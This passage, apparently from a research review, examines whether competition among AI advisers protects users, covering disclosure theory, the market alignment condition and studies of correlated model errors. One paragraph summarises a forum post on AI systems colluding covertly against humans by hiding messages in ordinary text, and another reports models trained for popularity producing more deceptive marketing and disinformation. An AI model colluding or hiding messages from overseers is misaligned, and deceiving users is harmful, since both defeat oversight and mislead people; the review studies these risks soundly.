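These are models of hiring, so any lesson for moral advice is only an inference. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares language models' advice with that of online communities and makes the connection as a conjecture. It suggests that moral diversity "may erode" as averaged advice gradually displaces judgement rooted in particular communities.

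The harm in the two-firm model mostly disappears with moral advice, because one person can use good advice without leaving less for others. Suppose people are looking for the consideration that settles a moral question, rather than an outstanding applicant. If a shared adviser finds it 70% of the time and less accurate independent advisers find it 50% of the time, the average person is better off with the shared adviser, which is a real argument for monoculture.

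But on the other 30% of questions, everyone who relies on the shared adviser misses the consideration. Because they all agree, none of them has any reason to look again. If ten people each use a different independent adviser, all ten miss it only about once in a thousand questions. Usually around five of them find it and can argue with the rest. How much this matters depends on whether people recognise a good reason when someone else offers it, because otherwise those who found the consideration won't persuade the others.

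Hedden and Raghavan's best reply on exclusion also fails here. A fixed number of jobs guarantees that someone gets hired, but the number of brothers whose families keep helping them isn't fixed. If the shared adviser is too hard on people who relapse, his sister, mother and oldest friend may all ask it and turn him away. Hedden and Raghavan accept a similar point about film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor, so a shared ranking would exclude more people. They expect juries to vary their choices to keep an audience, but his relatives have no such incentive.

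The slot-machine result may carry over better, since any number of people can try the same course of action. If an adviser discourages families from paying for a fourth treatment because a few early cases went badly, hardly anyone will find out whether a fourth treatment works. But she can get that kind of feedback only on the factual part of her problem. She won't learn from later events whether she owed him the money, so a mistake about that has to be found through argument, which requires someone who disagrees.

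Outsiders could examine a single adviser more thoroughly than fifty. That adviser could be an ensemble that draws on many models and presents several outlooks, which might deal with accidental errors, the only kind Hedden and Raghavan consider in their models. But whoever ran the ensemble would choose and weight its components, and could use that power to steer everyone at once.

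## What competition forces self-interested advisers to reveal

Separate companies, unlike the operator of a single ensemble, can expose one another. If one provider's adviser conceals something, a rival may gain by revealing it. The calculations so far left out this incentive and treated advisers as instruments with errors, built by companies that ignore each other. The incentive is the strongest theoretical argument for the safeguard, because it could work even if no provider cares about the user's interests.

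### Rivals who can expose each other

The economists Milgrom and Roberts examined this idea in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). The parties in their model can leave facts out but can't lie, because the listener can verify what they say. A sophisticated listener who knows what each party wants may not need competition. Suppose the woman asks an adviser sponsored by a treatment clinic about success rates. The adviser would quote the clinic's figures if they were good, so she can take their omission as a sign that they are poor. But she might not reason like that, or might not know about the sponsor. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to bring out the truth for such listeners.

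Competition forces self-interested advisers to reveal the whole truth if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known. For example, a clinic would tell a patient if a treatment usually works, and an insurer would tell her if it usually fails, so she learns which is true.

Later economists let the parties decide what evidence to produce. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that rivals may or may not reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, depending on what evidence each can supply. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, showed that more competition tends to bring out more information when every party can produce any kind of evidence. In another model, *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), rivals pitch their own proposals, and each discloses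 more as the number of rivals grows, though full disclosure requires infinitely many.

People behave somewhat as the theory predicts. In Wu and Ye's (2021) laboratory experiment, also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, two competing senders revealed more in total than a single sender did.

### The market alignment condition

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues 2026, first released in 2025) applies this reasoning to AI advisers. In its model, a user must choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts she doesn't know but the advisers have evidence about. Each adviser's provider has its own interest in what she does. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its adviser will reply at every point in any conversation. Training and releasing a model is roughly a commitment of this kind. The user then sees the rules, decides what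 to ask, and acts on what she learns. The providers are in equilibrium when none could do better by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs.

No single provider has to share her interests. Instead, her interests must be close to some weighted average of the providers' interests, which is the market alignment condition. Let u(a, y) measure, from 0 to 1, how good action a is for her when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) measure the same thing for provider i. There must be weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to one, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state of the facts

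|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ e

The formula includes c because adding the same amount to every option changes nobody's preferences.

Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor who consults several medical advisers, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every sponsor wants patients to get better but also wants to sell its own drug. No adviser is trustworthy alone, but because each sponsor favors a different drug, the sales motives cancel out when averaged.

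Suppose the treatment for the woman's brother is equally likely to work or fail, and two providers care about what she does. Provider A has a bias of +0.3 towards stopping the payments, and provider B has a bias of −0.1.

| | Value to her | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pays and the treatment works | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| She pays and the treatment fails | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| She stops paying | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

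Without advice she stops, because paying is worth only 0.5 on average. If she knew whether the treatment would work, she would pay only when it would, for an average of 0.7. A prefers her to stop either way, so it gains by keeping her ignorant. But with weights of 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B, the biases cancel exactly, so e is zero and the theorem guarantees her the full 0.7. B has an incentive to tell her, since it gets 0.65 on average if she knows and 0.5 if she doesn't.

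If every provider has A's bias, no choice of weights removes it. The best choice of c splits the error evenly between the two options, leaving paying 0.15 too low and stopping 0.15 too high. So e is 0.15, and the guarantee falls by 0.3, from 0.7 to 0.4. She still gets 0.6, because she can always ignore the advice and stop. Adding more providers with the same bias doesn't change this, just as averaging didn't remove a shared bias earlier.

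### Why withholding doesn't last

The main theorem compares the user's position with what she would get from one perfectly aligned adviser, whose provider wanted exactly what is best for her. In every equilibrium, she does at most 2e worse than that. The theorem assumes that such an adviser could tell her which action is best given all the evidence, so she would do the same thing whichever company told her.

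A court case from the same paper helps explain the proof, which is short. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 if a guilty defendant is convicted, 1 if an innocent one is, and nothing for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 if an innocent defendant is acquitted, 1 if a guilty one is, and nothing for a conviction. The prosecutor therefore always wants a conviction and the defence lawyer always wants an acquittal, but their payoffs add up to the judge's in every case.

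Two thirds of defendants are guilty. If either lawyer revealed the whole truth, the judge would always be right, and the average payoffs would be 2 for the judge, 4/3 for the prosecutor and 2/3 for the defence lawyer. Either lawyer can do this alone, so in equilibrium the prosecutor gets at least 4/3 and the defence lawyer at least 2/3. Their payoffs therefore add up to at least 2, so the judge also gets at least 2.

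The general proof assigns each provider a weight. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the conversation rule that is best for the user, so the weighted average of their payoffs is at least as high as it would be after such a switch. That average can differ from the user's own payoff by up to e in equilibrium and by up to another e after the switch, which adds up to 2e. The user doesn't need to know the weights or average the providers' advice.

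However, the theorem requires the providers to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues also consider the case where each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist. The prosecutor says nothing, because a judge with no information convicts. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, which leaves the judge just willing to acquit them all. The judge hears both lawyers and averages 5/3, the same as convicting everyone without listening, so balanced interests alone didn't help. For the woman to benefit from the theorem, companies must do more than compete for customers; they must shape their moral advice around what they expect rivals to reveal.

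### Users who choose one adviser or reason imperfectly

In one variant, the user tries all the advisers and then uses only the one that serves her best. She is again guaranteed the aligned adviser's result minus 2e, and this no longer depends on whether that adviser could have told her the best action. If she were doing worse than the guarantee, any provider could win her over by offering the aligned rule, and the market alignment condition implies that at least one would benefit from doing so. This would protect people who rely on a single adviser, as long as they choose well.

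In another variant, the user can make mistakes. She honestly reports what she currently thinks of each option, then chooses by "quantal response", a standard model of imperfect choice. She picks each option with probability proportional to exp(λ × its estimated value), so she usually takes the best one but sometimes a slightly worse one. With n options, she loses at most ln(n)/λ on average, or about 0.05 for three options and a λ of 20. The result also requires her evidence and the advisers' to overlap, meaning that having one makes the other less useful.

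Imperfect communication causes a further loss, which shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer. By the paper's formulas, ensuring with 95% reliability that the user's estimates of three options are within 0.1 of the truth could take 180 trillion rounds of conversation. Real conversations may settle far sooner than this worst case, but the guarantee for imperfect users is of little practical use on its own.

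### Tests of the condition

A market could satisfy the condition if every company aims at the user's interests and the companies' errors are independent. Collina and colleagues calculate how many companies would then be enough. For the woman's two options and two possible states of the facts, 254 companies would bring e down to 0.1 with 95% probability. The calculation is cautious, since well-chosen weights would need fewer companies, but it is also optimistic in assuming that the companies' errors have nothing in common.

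They then looked for the effect in data. They told GPT-4.1-mini to answer as an everyday person with common sense, and used its scores on 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral test cases, to stand in for the user's values. The providers were personas created by giving the same model up to 100 rewordings of that instruction. With all 100, the best weighted mix had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single persona, so its typical error was about 31% smaller. For film ratings, where real people's average ratings stood in for the user, the squared error fell by about 71%. Results were similar when the personas came from six different outlooks, including a utilitarian, a virtue ethicist and a legal analyst.

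This is weak support for the condition in a real market. One model given a hundred instructions is a doubtful substitute for a hundred companies, and in the moral test the same model also played the user. The test also measured average error, whereas e is the largest error for any action in any circumstances. A mix that matches her on 999 scenarios and is badly wrong on one has a large e. For films, the plain average of all the personas' opinions did worse than the best single persona.

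The equilibrium simulations test the theorem's conclusion. In small invented games and one built from film ratings, with up to five or six providers, the user always did at least as well as the bound. She usually did better, but sometimes she only matched it, so the bound can't be tightened in general. Adding a second provider often helped her a good deal. The conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition did not always help when the condition failed. These results don't show whether real companies' interests satisfy the condition.

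A test closer to real opinions used OpinionQA, a dataset that pairs Americans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys with answers from nine language models. For sampled respondents, the best weighted mix of models matched a person's answers more closely than the best single model did.

### Personal and anonymous advisers

All of this concerns one user, or many who want the same thing. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers users with different interests and finds that the results depend on whether an adviser can treat them differently. A chatbot with user accounts and a memory can do this, but an openly downloadable model can't, because everyone gets the same one.

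With personalised advisers, competition takes place separately for each user. The condition becomes that each provider's interests split into parts, one for each user, and that each user's interests are close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. If that holds, every user gets close to what an aligned adviser could give her from information the providers share. Only a suitable subset of providers has to satisfy the condition, and the others can't spoil the guarantee.

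The same condition can fail completely when advisers are anonymous. Suppose provider 1 mildly wants user 1 to know the truth but more strongly wants user 2 not to know it, while provider 2 has the opposite preferences. Anything either provider reveals reaches both users, so both providers stay silent and neither user learns anything. Something similar could happen with moral advice. A provider that would like to discuss assisted dying frankly with most adults might say little to anyone, because it worries more about how a few vulnerable users would respond.

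In some settings, the guarantee also holds for anonymous advisers under a stricter condition, which is that each provider in the subset wants some weighted combination of what its users want. Even then, adding a single user whom a provider wants to keep uninformed can remove the guarantee for everyone else, whereas users with personalised advisers keep theirs when someone new arrives.

Collina and colleagues checked both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Mixtures of models matched each group better than the best single model did, and adding models improved the match. Among political groups, very conservative people were consistently the hardest to match. Errors were 30–40% larger under the stricter condition. Its guarantee also multiplies the error by a factor that grows when no provider gives much weight to some group. With one model,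 that factor ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000. Even at 7, a user could lose up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 if e were 0.05. Adding one or two models lowered the factor sharply.

These tests treat a model's survey answers as its provider's interests. But a company whose chatbot answers like a moderate might still want users to depend on the chatbot, or to avoid topics that cause the company trouble. So the results are evidence of varied opinions, and only indirectly of varied motives. Personalisation can also harm users if competition fails, since a provider without rivals can use what it knows about each user to exploit her.

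### What the theorems take for granted

The theorem assumes that the user's interests are fixed before any adviser speaks, so it has the same problem as the jury theorems when the conversations shape what she values. A defender could treat the values she would reach after ideal reflection as another unknown fact that advisers help her discover, but that works only if such a fact exists and doesn't depend on the advice.

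The analysis also assumes that she understands how each adviser behaves, draws the right conclusions from its answers, and makes the best possible use of it. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised and say the companies, too, would need to find an equilibrium of a very complex game. In practice she might know an adviser only from its past answers, which could become a poor guide to its behaviour after an update.

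Competition cannot force providers to reveal what they don't know. If an accidental lean has left every adviser without some moral outlook, no rival can reveal that outlook.

Finally, the theorems assume that each provider acts alone. In equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing only its own rule, but providers might still gain by agreeing to change their rules together. The market alignment condition gives some protection against this too. When e is zero, any outcome that is worse for the user than the truth is also worse for at least one provider with a positive weight. In the woman's case, her ignorance raises A's payoff by 0.05 and lowers B's by 0.15. A would have to compensate B, which could still be worthwhile if A had far more money at stake or could offer B something else.

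The forum post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that future AI systems far more capable than people would strike such bargains even if their goals conflicted, because they could negotiate with each other much faster than people could negotiate with any of them. It compares their alliance to one between colonial powers that hate each other but divide a territory between them, trading concessions on matters the inhabitants never hear about. It also describes ways the systems could cooperate covertly, such as hiding messages in ordinary text or reasoning so similarly that each could predict the others without exchanging messages.

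Commenters disputed the history, pointing out that colonial powers often fought each other while local peoples took sides. One argued that systems partly aligned with people would form their own coalition. Another noted that a service has little opportunity to conspire if it forgets each request after answering it. That reply fits a simple question-and-answer service better than a chatbot with a long memory. For present-day moral advice, though, a conspiracy seems a smaller worry than a motive all the companies already share, because they can act on it without any agreement.

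### Competing for an audience that can't check

The obvious motive that competing advisers share is to win users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what training for popularity does to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained the models on the messages the audience preferred. In a version called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for deception and other problems.

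The headline figures are a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. But the sales figures come from two different training methods, and the election figures combine a gain by Llama with problems in Qwen. Matched results, all from training with text feedback, look like this:

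| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Most problems became more common even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. The increases were mostly small in absolute terms, and one result showed a clear decrease. With a second simulated audience, described by facts such as age and income instead of life stories, misrepresentation and populism still rose, election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.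 The experiment shows that competing for approval can make models more deceptive, but not that it reliably does.

A defender of the theory can reply that Milgrom and Roberts expected competition to fail for audiences like these, who saw two messages and had no way to check either. If users judged accurately which adviser served them best, a provider that wanted only to be chosen would have to serve them well. El and Zou themselves suggest that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, might reduce the problem.

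The condition is also less demanding than it first appears. Collina and colleagues point out that when the user picks a single adviser, the condition only has to hold for outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or under an aligned adviser. With personalised advisers, only a subset of providers needs to be suitable, so the guarantee would still hold if a few were deceptive.

All these replies assume that users can recognise the better adviser. In one of El and Zou's examples, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. A buyer can check the material when the parcel arrives. The woman may never get comparable evidence about what she owed her brother, so she could go on preferring an adviser that merely sounds wise.

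## How similar the answers and errors of different models are

The value of a second adviser depends on how often different models are wrong on the same questions. Researchers have measured this mostly with exam questions, because they have answer keys. They have also compared models' replies to open-ended requests, which are closer to requests for advice but much harder to score.

### How often two models make the same mistake

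Two good models agree on most exam questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions. Pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random picks from the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models, 349 models had answered about 12,000 questions, most of them with ten options. The average there was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

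Random picking is a weak baseline, though. Test writers choose wrong options that look plausible, so two students who had never met would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than if they picked at random.

Kim and colleagues' third test was closer to advice because it had no answer key. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared some of these ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. But both models' deviations are measured from the same human rating. If that rating is too low, both models will look too generous, so some of the shared error may be the human's.

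### What a rival company's model adds

The safeguard relies on competing companies' models making different mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a company made only a modest difference. When two models from the same company were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often on HELM, and 6.6 points more often on Hugging Face, than comparable models from different companies. Sharing a base architecture, which was public only for the Hugging Face models, added 7.6 points. Accuracy mattered much more on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer 13.5 points more often than two average ones. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

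Newer models show a similar pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a mix of maths, science and general-knowledge questions and on a harder exam. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models chose the better of two chatbot replies, a task that takes more judgement. Its same-provider figure covers only Google's Gemini models.

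| Task | Error correlation, same provider | Error correlation, different providers | Effective number for five advisers, same provider | Effective number for five advisers, different providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed exam questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Harder exam | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Judging chatbot replies | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The last two columns show the effective number of advisers, calculated with the earlier formula. By this rough measure, models from five rival companies are equivalent to about two independent advisers, and five models from one company are equivalent to nearly as many.

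Two models' errors overlap less when the models differ in capability. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of a leading model and a freely downloadable one had a correlation of only 0.07, which makes the pair worth almost 1.9 independent advisers, compared with 1.4 for two leading models from different companies. However, the leading models were more accurate on this test, and adding more independent judges did not always produce the most accurate majority.

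### Whether better models are more alike

People will usually want to consult the best advisers available, so it matters whether the best models are also the most alike. Answering this requires a measure that doesn't rise just because models become more accurate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that corrects for this:

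CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A model assigns a probability to each option, such as 70% to A and 30% to B. Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each picked according to its probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair. If the models give the right option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and every question has four options, chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/3. The second term is divided by three because two independent wrong answers match a third of the time.

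For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 65.3% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, their CAPA is 0.28. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means complete agreement. An older measure counted two models as agreeing whenever both were wrong, whereas CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions, the more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores. The trend also appeared within individual subjects and was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are.

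Similarity also makes a second adviser less useful for checking the first one's answer. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. If the woman asks a second chatbot whether the first one's reasoning is sound, it may approve a mistake because it would have made the same one.

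### Questions that defeat every model

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. Chen calculated from the correlations between pairs that this should have happened on only about 2% of problems. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some universal failures may also come from faulty answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 exam questions that all 37 tested models got "wrong". In some cases where the models converged on one answer, the test was at fault.

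When only some models fail, consulting several can show a person the right answer even if a majority vote would not select it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to correlated errors, but the inclusion of weaker models could explain it on its own. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so someone who consulted them all would almost always have seen the right answer, but would have needed a way to recognise it other than counting votes.

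Averaging numerical estimates can fail for the same reason. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, and they tended to err in the same direction on each question. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme cases, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. At a correlation of 0.65, all 15 models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In three of four comparisons, pooling the models hardly reduced the systematic part of their error, which would have fallen to about a quarter of its size if the models had been independent.

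### Whether hard questions explain the agreement

Claims that models agree too much depend on an assumption about how often independent models would agree, called the null model. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the choice of null model can determine the result. Two of them have a stake in the earlier work, because Nikhil Garg co-wrote Kim and colleagues' paper and Manish Raghavan co-wrote the model of two firms sharing a ranking.

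CAPA adjusts for each model's accuracy but treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 90% of the easy questions right and 10% of the hard ones, and within each half their results are independent. Each model is right half the time overall, so from accuracy alone we would expect them to be right or wrong together on 50% of questions. They are right or wrong together on 82%, which looks like a strong link between them.

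To allow for this, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives the probability that a model gets an item right as Φ(aθ + d), where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. They estimated these quantities from the HELM and Hugging Face results, then checked how much agreement remained unexplained. The excess correlation was far smaller than under the null models used by Kim and colleagues or Goel and colleagues. For some pairs, it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

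Jo and colleagues used "difficulty" broadly in this analysis. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that many models choose counts as a hard item. Kim and colleagues had counted the same shared wrong choices as evidence that models' errors are correlated.

Goel and colleagues had doubted that difficulty mattered much, because models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. But they were asking whether difficulty explains why better models are more alike, while Jo and colleagues asked whether it explains why models agree as much as they do, so both could be right.

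The result also depends on which models researchers compare, because they have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. Suppose every model in a study has learned the same false fact. They all miss the questions that depend on it, so the analysis classes those questions as hard and finds no agreement beyond what difficulty explains. Researchers can detect the shared error only if they include a model that gets those questions right, so monoculture is hardest to measure when all the available models share the error.

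Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with OpenAI's models. When they analysed these models alone, they found almost no excess correlation, even though the models probably share much of their design and training. The OpenAI models began to look correlated as the researchers added other companies' models to the analysis. The researchers also analysed 40 simple models of one type that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. These appeared unrelated until the researchers added models of other types.

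Jo and colleagues proved that a flexible enough null model can explain any pattern of agreement, so statistics alone can't settle how much agreement is too much. They advise researchers to choose a varied set of models and questions and to justify that choice. They also advise deciding on theoretical grounds which causes of agreement to treat as expected, such as similar ability, difficult questions or even shared training, then repeating the analysis with every reasonable null model and investigating any differences in the results.

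When Jo and colleagues followed this advice, they could not tell whether the HELM models were independent or too alike for the method to detect a link. The Hugging Face models, however, formed two clusters that matched who had built them. Differences in overall accuracy or subject knowledge did not explain these clusters. Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture was present.

For the woman deciding how far to trust five chatbots, the excess correlation matters less than the total. In the example with easy and hard questions, both models are wrong on 81% of the hard ones, so a second opinion rarely helps her there, even though only the questions link the models. The null model matters more when she decides whom else to ask. Her priest will also struggle with a question that is hard for everyone, but he may notice what the models all missed if it is hard only for models trained in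 a particular way. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by comparing similar models, so they need answers from differently built models or from people.

### Replies to open-ended requests

People who want advice rarely choose from a list of four options. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests people had made to a chatbot. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and describe 25 of the models in detail. Each model wrote 50 replies to every request, and software converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score. Replies to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical replies score 1.

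When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its replies had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some replies shared whole phrases, such as "sleek, without compromising", which DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used in a description of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 replies to each request that were most similar to one another came from about eight different models on average.

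Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that unrelated requests are the wrong comparison, because any two sensible replies to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. Using replies from 43 of the original models, they examined pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the stricter comparison still showed some convergence.

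Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read the metaphors for time, and it found that 90.2% of the original replies compared time to a river. The replies varied very little, but people have also made this comparison since Heraclitus. Without human replies to the same request, nobody could tell whether the models' metaphors were less varied than people's.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared replies from 23 downloadable models with replies from about three volunteers to each of 390 requests in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.657 between replies from two different people, 0.750 between replies from two different models, and 0.857 between two replies from the same model. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave replies that were more alike than people's. The other eight pairs all involved very small models that often wrote nonsense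 in languages other than English. Basque was the only language in which people's replies were more alike than the models'.

On this scale, a second model provides about half of the extra variety that a second person would. But the models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers. Davey and colleagues checked that length didn't explain the repetition within a single model but did not report the same check across different models.

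Similarity scores also can't show whether the answers are right. If five chatbots all tell the woman to stay in touch with her brother, they may share good sense or a blind spot. The scores don't reliably show whether the chatbots give the same advice, either. A reply that told her to stop paying and one that told her to continue could score as very similar, because both would discuss addiction, money and family.

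### How many different claims a model makes

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted claims instead of comparing whole replies. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. Software split the 1.7 million replies into about 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. The researchers then calculated

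diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims with meaning i. If a model makes 1,000 different claims equally often, its diversity is 1,000. If it repeats a few of them most of the time, its diversity is much lower.

No model was as diverse as an ordinary web search. The most diverse, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, while the top 40 Google results averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. (The University of Copenhagen's announcement of the findings, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), puts GPT-5 at least 18.7% below Google, but these averages put it about 16% below.) Letting models use web pages raised their diversity by roughly 70% on average. Large models were less diverse than small ones. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, likewise found that leading models often reduce a large range of valid answers to a small standard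 set.

Wright and colleagues also found that newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family they tested except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest gains in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. This is compatible with Goel and colleagues' finding that better models make more similar mistakes, because Wright and colleagues measured variety within each model rather than similarity between models. Each new model could make a wider range of claims than its predecessor while all the new models made the same claims. Two models could also each make a narrow range of claims but differ from each other, in which case consulting both would help a good deal. Wright and colleagues' results don't show which of these is happening.

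The researchers found that models tend to leave out material from local-language sources. They compared the models' claims about country-specific topics with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The English version was significantly better represented for five of eight countries, and the local version was not for any of them. The researchers asked their questions in English, so this may not hold for someone who asks in another language.

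### Similar wording and similar ideas

Advisers that share phrases may still offer different ideas. Wording and ideas are easier to separate on Kaggle, a website where people compete to solve the same data problem and many publish their programs. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared 61,565 of these programs from 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026, using one measure for the literal code and another for the general approach. After ChatGPT's release, programs within a contest became more alike in their code, but Burtch found no significant narrowing in approach.

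The clearest convergence was in the choice of "seed", a number that programmers often set to make a program's random steps repeatable. Almost any number will do, and hardly anyone cares which is used. Many programmers chose 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, even before chatbots. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a seed used 42.

Burtch's explanation is that people specify the parts of a task they care about and leave the rest to the AI, so only the delegated parts converge on the AI's defaults. The evidence is indirect, because Burtch studied people's finished work, and contests reward those who try something different. Approaches were also slightly more similar in contests with more signs of AI use, but only on one of two measures, and the effect was about half the size of the effect on code.

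Someone with a moral problem may leave more choices to an adviser than a programmer does. The woman chooses the consideration herself if she asks whether a promise she made to her mother still binds her. But if she asks only whether it would be wrong to stop paying, each adviser has to decide which considerations matter, and on Burtch's account those are the choices that different advisers are most likely to make in the same way.

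## How far models agree on moral and political questions

Models' agreement on the woman's question about her brother is harder to interpret than their agreement on exam questions, because her question has no answer key. Several research teams have put the same moral or political questions to models from competing companies, and the models mostly gave the same answers. The answers may match because the models responded to the same good reasons, because their providers trained them all to be cautious, or because they share a bias.

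### Verdicts on moral dilemmas

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model judged every scenario three times in "instant" mode and three times in "thinking" mode, which lets it reason before answering. Madur measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

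alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For yes-or-no verdicts, observed disagreement is how often two models differ on the same scenario. Expected disagreement is how often they would differ if someone shuffled all the verdicts among the scenarios. As with CAPA, 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In instant mode, alpha was 0.781, meaning the models disagreed about a fifth as often as they would if their verdicts were shuffled. Any two models gave the same verdict on about 90% of scenarios. Overall alpha was nearly the same in thinking mode (0.789).

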